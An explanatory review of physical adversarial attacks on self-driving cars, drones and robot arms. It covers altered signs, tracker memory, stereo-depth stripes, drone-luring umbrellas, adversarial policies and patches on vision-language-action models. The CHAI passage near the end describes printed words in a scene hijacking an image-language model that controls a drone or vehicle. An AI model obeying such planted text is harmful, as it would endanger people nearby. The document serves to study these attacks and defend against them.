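Even without an attacker, a detector may find a distant sign in one frame and miss it in the next, so the car uses a tracker to link detections from successive frames. The tracker starts a record of a sign after several detections in a row and deletes it only after several misses in a row. Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, requires four detections and six misses. Once the record exists, an attack that hides the sign in every other frame won't delete it.

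The same misreading of a sign could put a wrong number on the dashboard of one vehicle and change the speed of another. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems on sale. Volvo's trucks read speed limits and show them on the dashboard. Ford's commercial vehicles also pass the limits to the cruise control. Tesla's system brakes for a stop sign by itself, halts at the line and waits until the driver presses the accelerator.

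Some tests that sound like tests of cars cover only a sign-recognition system. For the "drive-by tests" in *Rogue Signs* (2018), researchers mounted a GoPro behind a windscreen, drove towards altered signs at about 10 mph, and ran every fifth frame through their own sign-recognition system, not one built into the car. Their system gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen in 95.74% of the frames in which it detected the sign.

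### The simulated car that kept stopping

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much the later steps matter. They printed full-size copies of five stop signs from earlier hiding attacks, stood them beside a road and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. In each of nine distance bands, they recorded how often the detector targeted by the attack detected the sign.

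They then put those rates into a driving simulator. If the detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulator randomly dropped 60% of detections at that distance. The rest of the simulated car used a standard tracker, a route planner from Apollo and speed control from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot.

The detectors missed the altered signs in about 45% of frames on average, and in 71.2% for the most effective attack. Yet in cases where the car stopped properly for an ordinary sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, none of the five altered signs made it run the stop line.

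Braking distance explains the result. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack cut the detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2% at 20 to 25 metres from the sign, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker therefore had a record of the sign while the car still had room to brake, and hiding the sign at closer range came too late to matter.

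The averages also make the attacks look more effective than they were. The 71.2% came from a detector that never found even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres, a range that covers five of the nine distance bands. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

Wang and colleagues then improved the attacks. Designers of earlier attacks had averaged over simulated views in which every size of sign was equally common. In a real approach, a sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears with a width of

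*s* = *f* × *L* / *D*

where *f* depends on the camera's lens. Suppose the sign is 20 pixels wide from 40 metres. It is 40 pixels wide from 20 metres and 80 from 10, so a car at a steady speed spends twice as long on the first doubling as on the second. In general, the share of frames in which the sign has size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². The researchers made the simulated views follow this pattern and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop or the detector could not yet see the sign.

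Together, the two changes raised the share of runs in which the car failed to stop at the sign by about 70 percentage points on average. After a further adjustment, one attack on the detector YOLO v5 succeeded in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car has to start braking from farther away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

So the failures of the older attacks did not prove that the later steps protect a car from an attacker who plans for them. But this test used a simulated car, whose tracker deleted a sign after missing it a few times in a row. Some production cars keep a sign in memory for much longer.

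### Thirty combinations on four production cars

Several members of the same group later tested cars on sale in the United States. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They promised the makers not to name the four, but listed five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

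The researchers tried to hide two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit. Car makers don't publish their sign-reading software, so the researchers prepared the attacks on two substitutes, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on them transferring to the cars. They chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and the attack in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022).

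None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. On the original kind of test, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the poor results in other tests.

The researchers set up the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove each car past them at 5 mph, the speed limit there. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that meant before the car passed it. The three cars that read speed limits showed a new limit only as they passed the sign, which is where the limit begins.

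Not every car read both signs, so there were five pairings of car and sign. The researchers tested each pairing with three attacks, each prepared on two substitute detectors, and drove each of the 30 combinations three times.

| Car | Signs it reads | Keeps a sign in memory after it disappears | Combinations tried | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | Stop and speed limit | Yes | 12 | 2 |
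| 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 6 | 0 |

Two of the 30 combinations hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three drives. One used Eykholt's attack prepared on Faster R-CNN, and the other used Zhao's prepared on YOLO v5. The other 28 combinations failed in every drive, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% when their attacks transferred to other detectors.

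Those two figures measure different things. The original papers mostly counted the frames in which a research detector missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives in which a car failed to show it. Still, the published rates did not predict which attack would work on a car. Jia's attack had the highest rate, 89.8%, but did not hide a sign from any of the four cars, while Eykholt's had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

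Three drives is a small sample for any one combination of attack and car. An attack that works on one drive in three would fail on all three about 30% of the time. Bad luck is a much less likely explanation for 84 failures across 28 combinations, so the general result is more certain than the result for any one combination.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, although the tests covered one model from each of four brands.

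### How one glimpse can be enough

The low success rate led Wang and colleagues to look for something in the cars that their substitute detectors lacked. They parked each car, placed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had stood. In every trial, Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded as if the sign were still there. A normal tracker retains an object for at most about three seconds after it disappears. These cars had stored the sign with its position and cleared it only after passing that position.

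This memory makes a real sign harder to hide and a false one easier to plant, because the car stores a sign after reading it once at any point on the approach. Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its average success rate is 50% whether it hides a sign or creates one. On a car with this kind of memory, though, it would always fail to hide a sign and always succeed in creating one.

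To estimate the effect without buying a fleet of cars, the researchers divide the distance *d* from which a detector can normally read the sign into *n* equal stretches. They measure the attack's success rate *f*ᵢ in each stretch. If the car travels at speed *v* and needs to see a sign for a time *t* to store it, each stretch contains *k* separate chances to do so:

*k* = *d* / (*n* × *v* × *t*)

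A hiding attack has to succeed at every one of them, and an appearing attack has to succeed at least once:

success in hiding = product over all stretches of (*f*ᵢ)ᵏ

success in appearing = 1 − product over all stretches of (1 − *f*ᵢ)ᵏ

For example, if a car has 20 independent chances to store a sign as it approaches, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance has about a 12% probability (0.9²⁰) of hiding it for the whole approach. An attack that creates a false sign only 10% of the time at each chance has about an 88% probability (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

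The number of chances a car gets to store a sign depends on its speed. If a car can read a sign from 45 metres and needs a full second to store it, it gets about 20 chances at 5 mph but only three or four at 30 mph. At the higher speed, the same hiding attack would succeed about 70% of the time instead of 12%, and the same appearing attack about 30% instead of 88%. The slow drives in the car park may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. How much weaker depends on how quickly a car can store a sign. The tests showed that one second is enough, but not whether a fraction of a second would be. If it would, a fast car would also get more chances.

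The formulas also treat each chance as independent, but a pattern that hides a sign from 20 metres away will probably hide it from 19 as well. Such clustering makes it easier to hide a sign for a whole approach than the formulas imply, and harder to plant a false one.

Wang and colleagues applied their measure to printed stop signs, using speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second. The attackers had full access to the detector.

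| Hiding attack | Average success over all distances | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

An attack can fail because it works poorly over one part of the car's approach. Jia's attack hid the sign 88.9% of the time within 5 metres but only 3.1% of the time between 15 and 20 metres. The average estimated success rate fell to 12.6% when the attacks had to transfer to other detectors. Zhao's group also designed an appearing attack, which makes a detector detect a sign that isn't there. Its estimated success rate was 87.6% with full access to the detector and 64.2% after transfer.

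Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. All six attacks on car 1 failed even though it showed no evidence of having a memory, while two attacks completely hid the stop sign from car 2, which did have one. The researchers call memory one potential major factor, and say they don't know why car 2's stop sign recognition was so much easier to defeat than its speed limit recognition.

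### False and misread signs on production cars

Outside that study, most successful attacks on production vehicles made the car report a wrong sign rather than miss a real one. In the earliest, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tried to make a car read one speed limit as another. They worked for Harman, a car electronics company, and had no access to the inner workings of the car's sign reader.

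The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their designs to transfer, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been slow and expensive. They therefore showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen, photographed them from different distances and angles, and ran a second classifier on the photographs. About 100 designs fooled it from more than 90% of the positions where it recognized the original sign. They printed some of these, put them up around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h.

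Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The printed designs had already passed a demanding test, so this doesn't mean that 40% of all altered signs would work. The 40% also includes some cases where the sign reader froze for about a minute. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if the car showed nothing, although that would have satisfied someone trying to hide a sign.

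In the best-known demonstration, an altered sign affected the car's speed. In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, which read signs with a camera from the supplier Mobileye. McAfee's researchers began with four calculated stickers on a 35 mph sign, then kept removing stickers to see when the attack would stop working. Eventually, they needed only a piece of black tape about two inches long, which extended the middle bar of the 3, to make the camera read the sign as 85 mph.

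These cars could also set their cruise control from the speed limit they had read. When the tester double-tapped a lever to switch on the cruise control, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before it got there. So one altered sign had affected every step from camera to motor. But the driver had to switch the function on at the right moment and could override it.

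The tape also shows that an attacker may not need a calculated perturbation. People could still read the sign as 35, and many did not realise anyone had altered it. The tape did not fool a newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 car, but McAfee described its testing of that camera as very limited. Many Teslas on the road still had the older camera.

*Signs from above*, by the Cyber@BGU research group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, describes a different approach. A drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building beside a narrow street. A Mobileye 630 Pro in a passing Renault Captur treated the projection as a real sign and alerted the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. The device only informs the driver, so the car did not speed up. A person would also have seen a speed limit sign on the wall, so this was more an ordinary forgery than an adversarial example.

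Before their own tests, Wang and colleagues knew of only two studies that had tested on a production vehicle whether patches or posters could hide a real sign or make a false one appear. Jia's group succeeded on one car but did not name the model, and in 2024 Sato and colleagues made a false sign appear in one Tesla model. Both groups tried each attack only once. Jia's group later failed on four other cars, which is a good reason not to generalise from a single vehicle.

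Ma and colleagues reported the highest success rate in 2025, when they tested image-generated signs on two production cars and the false sign appeared in 97% of runs. They tried to make one car report a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "children crossing" sign. They drove past each poster ten times, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the display. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so that one success could not count twice.

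False signs succeeded far more often than attempts to hide real ones, as the memory formulas predict. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the cars and the attacks both differed. The cars also only displayed the false signs, and the emergency stops that Ma and colleagues reported happened in a simulator.

How memory affects a misread sign, like the taped 35, depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, which Wang and colleagues did not test. If it does, the attack on a speed limit sign has to work at the last moment before the car passes. If the first reading stays, the attack has to work from far away.

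### Maps, other sensors and end-to-end driving

A car could check what its camera reads against a map of known signs. This can't explain why the attacks in the car park failed, because no map contained the signs that the researchers had just put on a roof. On a public road, a car could use a map to catch a stop sign that its camera had missed, or to question an 85 mph limit in a town. But when Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that sell sign-reading cars, they found no mention of anything except the camera for 12 of them. A map is also little help with temporary signs at roadworks, where the camera may be right and the map out of date.

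Radar and lidar help less against altered signs than against attacks that hide a pedestrian or another car. They measure distances with radio waves and laser light, so they can detect an object at the roadside, but they are poorly suited to reading the number painted on it.

A car can't store a pedestrian's position and rely on it a minute later. In a 2023 simulation of a car with no second sensor to correct its camera, an existing attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide the wearer caused a collision in 47% of runs. An improved version of the attack caused collisions in 82% of runs.

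Attackers can fool some distance sensors too. A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing two pictures taken from slightly different positions. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) misled such cameras with simple repeating patterns, without calculating any perturbation. The patterns made obstacles appear to one commercial camera up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. The method also affected a model that combines stereo pictures with lidar. In a real driving test, misleading the camera for half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving software framework. A second sensor therefore makes an attack harder only if the attacker can't mislead both sensors, or if the car handles disagreement between them well.

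End-to-end driving changes the problem more because a single network turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands, with no separate sign detector. The network may have no list of stored signs for an attack to defeat, and an attacker can target the steering itself. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes patches that altered a model's steering in a consistent way, so the attacker could switch between them to lead the vehicle along a chosen route. Patches prepared on one family of driving models also worked on two others.

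The researchers then tested the method on a physical research vehicle in two environments, showing the patches on a phone screen, and hijacked it as planned in both. This is evidence that removing the sign detector does not remove the weakness, but a production car might respond differently.

Most of the 2026 studies of altered signs also didn't test production cars. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked sign classifiers with patterns of near-infrared light, which cameras can detect but people can't see. They report high success rates on 12 research models from up to 20 metres away. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two paper strips on a real 35 mph sign caused ordinarily trained classifiers to get 10 of 16 photographs wrong. All the photographs were taken from less than 5 metres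 away, where a car at normal speed would already be passing the sign.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for tests on real hardware in which the vehicle's response to one image changes the next image it sees. For production cars, the clearest gap is a test of that kind at road speed. Tesla's stop sign function is an obvious candidate because it brakes automatically. Li and colleagues measured its behaviour in Wisconsin, but used only ordinary signs and lights. Given how the function works, a false stop sign should make the car halt until the driver presses the accelerator, and hiding a real one would leave the driver to stop the car.

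All the production vehicles in these tests had a driver who could do either, but a robotaxi has none. People have also found simpler ways to interfere with robotaxis. In *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, Tangermann (2026) reports that a man in Denver had been trapping Waymo's driverless cars by placing ordinary traffic cones around them. The cars recognised the cones correctly and stayed where they were.

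## What can go wrong when robots and drones act on what they see?

Robots and drones that act on what they see can fail at their tasks, brake for no reason or fly at the person they are following. Researchers have caused each of these failures on real hardware, but the highest failure rates mostly come from simulators.

When a robot misreads a camera image, it makes the wrong movement, which changes the next image it receives. Engineers call this cycle of looking, acting and looking again a control loop. A classifier that only labels photographs has no such loop, so mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next.

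### When later pictures correct an error

A loop can shrink an error or enlarge it. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup and takes a new picture after every small movement. Let *e* be its distance from the right path. In a very simple model,

next *e* = *a* × current *e* + *b*

where *b* is the error that a misleading picture adds, and *a* is the share of the old error that remains after the arm has looked again and adjusted.

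Suppose one misleading picture pushes a robot arm off course by 1 centimetre, and the error is multiplied by *a* with each new picture. If *a* is 0.5, the error is below a millimetre four pictures later. If *a* is 1.1, because being off course makes the next movement slightly worse, the error grows to 6.7 centimetres after 20 pictures. A printed pattern is harder to recover from than a momentary glitch because it stays in view and adds another centimetre with each picture. The total error still never exceeds 2 centimetres if *a* is 0.5, but it reaches 57 centimetres after 20 pictures if *a* is 1.1.

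Some robot arms use vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In a test from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a real arm had to put a slice of bread in a basket. When the researchers put a printed patch in front of the camera, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It carried on with the task when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back.

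The length of the task matters too. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests in which short, tightly constrained movements were hard to disrupt, because the robot arm could correct small deviations before the end. On long tasks the deviations accumulated, and the arm often ran out of time. An older, weaker patch usually caused only a brief detour.

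A robot cannot correct some errors even if it interprets the next image perfectly, such as when its arm has already knocked a cup off a table.

### A drone that keeps coming closer

Drones that follow people are the clearest case of a feedback loop making an error worse. Tracking software draws a box around the person, and the drone moves to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies forward as if the person had moved away. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed umbrellas with patterns that make the tracker draw the box too small.

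A person's width in the picture is proportional to 1 divided by their distance. If the tracker draws the box at a share *r* of its proper width, the drone therefore flies forward until

new distance = *r* × old distance

With *r* at 0.5, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 6. To bring it closer, the researchers designed a pattern that makes the tracker lock onto a smaller and smaller part of it as the camera approaches. The box therefore keeps shrinking, and the drone never reaches a distance at which the box is the right size.

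They tested this on two tracking models whose workings they knew fully, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. The improved patterns brought the drone within half a metre of the umbrella every time, while the simpler ones never did. For safety, a person carried the drone forward instead of flying it, until the box was back to its original size. The test therefore reproduced the geometry of the loop but not the drone's momentum or the wind.

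Xie and colleagues also tried the attack on three consumer drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, without knowing how their software worked. These drones did fly, and the demonstrations ended with a drone either crashing or coming within reach of a net gun. In one recorded flight, the DJI Mini's tracker locked onto a small part of the umbrella, and the drone flew forward at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5.

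Part of the effect seems to come from showing the tracker an image that resembles a person. An umbrella with an ordinary photograph of the tracked person scored 36.0% on a measure that rises as the tracker's box shrinks, compared with 53.6% for the calculated patterns. The pattern that transferred best to other trackers also looked rather like a standing person. With new people in new places, however, the photograph scored only 12.6%, while the calculated patterns scored 34.0%.

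### The goalkeeper that falls over

If a robot also responds to other robots, an attacker may be able to fool it with another robot's movements, without printing anything. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots using only an opponent's movements. A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that a robot uses to choose its next movement. The victims had learned two-player games by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The researchers then kept each victim's network fixed and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, without access to the network's internals.

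In one game, a penalty shoot-out, the new goalkeeper fell over and writhed on the ground in contorted positions instead of trying to save the ball. The kicker failed to kick the ball or fell over as well. In another game, a runner had to get past a blocker to reach a finishing line. The new blocker never stood up either, but it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would confuse a robot that had only met upright opponents. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the running and wrestling games, so strangeness alone can't explain the blocker's success. They won 30 to 50% of games in the penalty shoot-out, where a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score. The blocker is therefore better evidence than the writhing goalkeeper, although the goalkeeper is more famous.

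The researchers then blindfolded the runner by replacing the numbers for its opponent's position with fixed values from a typical start. The blindfolded runner did worse than before against a normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but won 99% against the blocker on the ground. That blocker had never touched the runner and could beat it only by affecting what it saw.

The attack was weaker when the rules restricted the attacker's posture. A sumo wrestler loses by falling over, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

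Retraining the runner against the fallen blocker cut that blocker's wins from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained another blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first. But the new blocker had to trip the runner, which suggests that retraining had made the runner harder to confuse.

All of this happened in a simulator, and the robots received each other's joint positions as numbers instead of camera images. The lesson for real robots is mainly about testing. Gleave told MIT Technology Review that researchers usually train and test such systems in the same environment, whereas they test a classifier on new images. The victims had also practised for a very long time against opponents that were trying to win, but never against one lying on the floor in a position that made them fail.

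Gleave told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he expected programs like AlphaGo, which look several moves ahead, to be much harder to fool. An opponent developed later almost always beat the Go program KataGo.

### Stripes that change the distance

Machines sometimes misread a scene for reasons other than neural network errors. Bhupathiraju and colleagues misled stereo cameras with repeating patterns they designed without machine learning.

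A stereo camera finds the same point in its left and right pictures and measures how far the point has shifted sideways between them. Nearby objects shift more:

distance = *f* × *B* / shift

Here *B* is the gap between the two lenses and *f* is the focal length in pixels. With a gap of 0.1 metres and a focal length of 800 pixels, an obstacle 10 metres away shifts by 8 pixels. If the obstacle has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, each stripe in the left picture matches several stripes in the right one equally well. If the software picks a stripe next to the correct one, it measures a shift of 4 or 12 pixels and calculates a distance of 20 or 6.7 metres.

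Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how engineers calibrate the cameras, both of which can affect the matching. They tested two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo pictures with lidar, and two commercial cameras. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the same basic weakness appeared across these systems. *DoubleStar* (2021) had exploited a similar mistake with two bright lights, which the software matched with each other and mistook for a nearby obstacle.

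These errors are therefore poor evidence that neural networks learn strange categories, because an algorithm that has learned nothing makes them too, for reasons engineers can explain. A network could in principle do better by using other clues, such as the usual size of a car, but disappointingly the tested networks didn't avoid the problem. Training can also add weaknesses that attackers can exploit. For example, *DepthVanish* (2025) used optimisation to design repeating patches against neural stereo models.

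Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* that flat pictures made to look three-dimensional fooled leading depth-estimation systems. A person may see the same false depth in these pictures, so they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense.

In the road test that triggered emergency braking, the Florida researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made part of the car seem closer than it was. They also showed the attack at speeds of up to 40 km/h, but only in a simulator. Even if later frames give the right distance, the car relying on them has already braked hard, and the driver behind it may not have time to react. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says the same error can happen without an attacker, and the university gives the stripes of a fence as one possible cause.

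### Robot arms that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model controls more of the process from seeing to acting than a sign detector or a depth camera does. At each step, a typical model for a robot arm produces seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper.

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) point out that OpenVLA, a freely available model, divides the range of each movement into 256 steps, so picking the step next to the right one barely changes what the robot arm does. They therefore used full access to the model to design colourful patches that push the arm's movements as far as possible from the correct ones.

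An outsider would rarely have that access, and *When Alignment Fails* (2025) criticised earlier attacks for often assuming it. Later studies assumed less access. The attack in the 2026 study by Wang's group used some of the model's internal information but only the first few frames of each task. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) designed a patch on one model and tested it on related models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* also tested patches made without access to the model's internals.

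In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two models, Pi0 and RDT, using only the models' outputs. They placed a patterned ball with a 3-centimetre radius, rather than a flat patch, on the table among the other objects. Calculating the pattern took about a week on one powerful chip for each combination of model and task.

The table shows how often the robots failed at their tasks, first normally and then under attack.

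| Study | Access to the attacked model | Failures in simulation | Failures on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Full for one version, none for its variants | 23.5%, rising to 100% | Just over 43% of attacks succeeded |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Partial | 81% under attack | 28%, rising to 88%; 42%, rising to 92% |
| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | None, but full access to a related model | 1.75%, rising to 94.25% | Not reported |
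| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | No access to internals | 23.5%, rising to 86% | Demonstration with the bread only |
| Yang and colleagues, Pi0 | Outputs only | 24.9%, rising to 63.6% | 39.8%, rising to 71.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, RDT | Outputs only | 42.9%, rising to 74.3% | 56.8%, rising to 82.4% |

The attacks clearly work on real arms, and the 2026 result from Wang's group is the strongest, with 50 normal and 50 attacked trials of each of two tasks. Limiting an attacker's access doesn't protect a robot either. But the rows are hard to compare because the models, tasks and attacks all differ. Some results labelled "physical" also come from simulators. *When Robots Obey the Patch* uses the word for a patch designed on a model trained with real-world data. In simulated tasks, that patch made a related model fail about 60% of the time, compared with 94.25% for a patch designed on simulated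 data. Both patches were weaker against versions of the model tuned separately for each group of tasks.

These robots also fail often without any attack, and an unfamiliar object in view can make them fail more. In the 2024 study, a patch of random noise raised failures in simulation only from 23.5% to 28.3%. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a plain patch raised them from 23.5% to 39.5%, about a quarter of the total rise under attack. Yang and colleagues didn't report a test with a plain ball, so it's unclear how much of their effect came from the ball's pattern. When they tested the robots on cluttered tables in varied lighting, Pi0's success rate fell from 75.1% to 35.4% even without the ball, slightly lower than its 36.4% on a tidy table with the ball.

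Some of the 2024 patches look strikingly like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely too much on how the arms look in their training pictures, which show few kinds of robot from few camera positions.

Not every failed task is dangerous. In the simulated tests, an arm that ran out of time counted as a failure, just like one that swung out of the camera's view. But the 2024 study also reports erratic movements on the real arm that could have endangered people nearby.

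Models that understand language may also treat printed words in a scene as instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) found this weakness in systems where a general image-and-language model decides what a drone or vehicle should do. The researchers had no access to the models' internals but knew the task and the operator's instructions. In simulated tests, their best success rates were 95.5% for tracking objects, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for landing a drone. On a small real vehicle, the best rate was over 87%. People can read the same words, so the model's mistake is about whose instructions to follow, and making it better at recognising objects would not correct that.

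### What safeguards outside the model can contain

A speed limit enforced by a separate controller still works when the model is wrong. Suppose an arm takes half a second to stop after someone presses the emergency button. In that time, it could travel another metre at a steady 2 metres a second, but only 12.5 centimetres at 0.25 metres a second, and at the slower speed it would hit with one sixty-fourth of the energy. Yang and colleagues designed their attack to change the direction of movements because robots already limit their speed. A speed limit reduces the force of an accident, but a slow arm can still drop a bottle or put it in the wrong place.

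A minimum distance works in a similar way. If a drone had a separate distance sensor and was programmed not to fly within 3 metres of anything, the umbrella could not make the drone crash into the person holding it. But Xie and colleagues give the range of a net gun as 9 metres, so the drone could still come close enough for someone to capture it with one.

When a car has a second sensor, the rule for handling disagreement between the two determines which attacks become easier. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to cause a collision but only one to cause a needless stop. If it brakes only when both agree, the opposite is true. The sensors also have to fail for different reasons for the second to add protection, and thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked too, according to heise's *Study*.

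Software can also check whether a tracker's output makes sense over time. One such check caught 60.7% of the basic umbrella attacks, but only 2.8% after Xie and colleagues redesigned the patterns to evade it. Another flagged 52.4% of the redesigned attacks, but it also flagged 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas, which would be too many false alarms for it to be useful in the rain.

The Florida group instead changed the depth software so that a classical algorithm recognises a repeating pattern and avoids choosing a wrong distance, and they modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. These changes address a known cause of error, whereas a speed limit or an emergency stop also helps with errors nobody has thought of. Stopping is a good response for a robot arm holding a slice of bread, but a car that stops suddenly in fast traffic may cause a collision.

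## Is there a danger without an attacker, and why would an attacker bother?

Image classifiers make dangerous mistakes even without an attacker, though chance mistakes are harder to repeat than ones somebody has searched for. Saboteurs have little reason to alter a road sign subtly when they can remove it. People who want to avoid surveillance cameras have a clearer motive, and some are already trying adversarial patterns.

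### Just take the stop sign down

By 2019, the worry about road signs had reached policymakers. Harvard's Belfer Center (2019) warned that someone with a little tape could make a driverless car mistake a stop sign for a green light, and that physical objects could now be used for cyberattacks.

No adversarial example has been publicly confirmed to have caused a crash or an injury. Portside's *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool* opens with a car that speeds through a junction because of four stickers on a stop sign, then says that this has not happened. Nature (2024) reported that such worries had never materialised outside the laboratory. McAfee's tape had already fooled a production Tesla in 2020, but McAfee's own researchers had placed the tape.

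CSET points out that successful attacks might go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases does not prove there have been none. It quotes a National Security Agency official who called research on detecting attacks "far less mature" than research on performing them. After a crash, an investigator who saw a strip of tape on a sign might not think to test the car's camera on it.

Sceptics' simpler explanation is that nobody needs such attacks. Nicholas Frosst, who worked on adversarial examples at Google, told Nature that anyone who wants to confuse a driverless car can "just take the stop sign down".

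Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had developed this objection at length in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Ian Goodfellow, whose panda example had made the subject famous, was a co-author. They examined the threat models in well over fifty papers on defences, meaning what each paper assumed an attacker wants, knows and can do. Nearly all gave the attacker a randomly chosen image and allowed only changes within a small size limit. Gilmer and colleagues asked which attackers would ever have to follow these rules, and compared the rules with the limits that real attackers face.

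| What the attacker has to preserve | Example | Does the change have to be tiny? |
|---|---|---|
| Every visible detail of a given image | Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing one | Yes |
| The content of a given picture or video | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | No, because viewers will accept odd cropping |
| An appearance that arouses no suspicion | A banned person passing guards and a face recognition camera | No, because any normal-looking face will do |
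| A message or a function | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs | No, because the attacker can write it from scratch |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | No |

People do attack learned classifiers in several of these ways. Spammers compose pictures from scratch to get past filters, and pirates film a television screen to get past copyright checks. They make large, obvious changes because nothing requires the changes to be small.

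A saboteur at a junction could likewise put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues note that the detector will miss a fallen sign every time, from every angle and in any light, and that knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning. They add that signs also blow over in the wind and that some junctions are missing signs they should have. A car that crashes whenever it fails to detect a stop sign is therefore unsafe whether or not anyone attacks it, and a better classifier would not be enough to make it safe.

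They found similar problems with other popular examples. A driver might alter a number plate to avoid a speeding ticket, but a person may check the photograph if the machine misreads the plate. A spray that overexposes the plate would defeat the person too. A fraudster might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but a bank clerk who compares the cheque with the transaction will reverse the payment, so an ordinary forgery may work better. Someone who has to get past both a camera and a guard would prefer a good mask to patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

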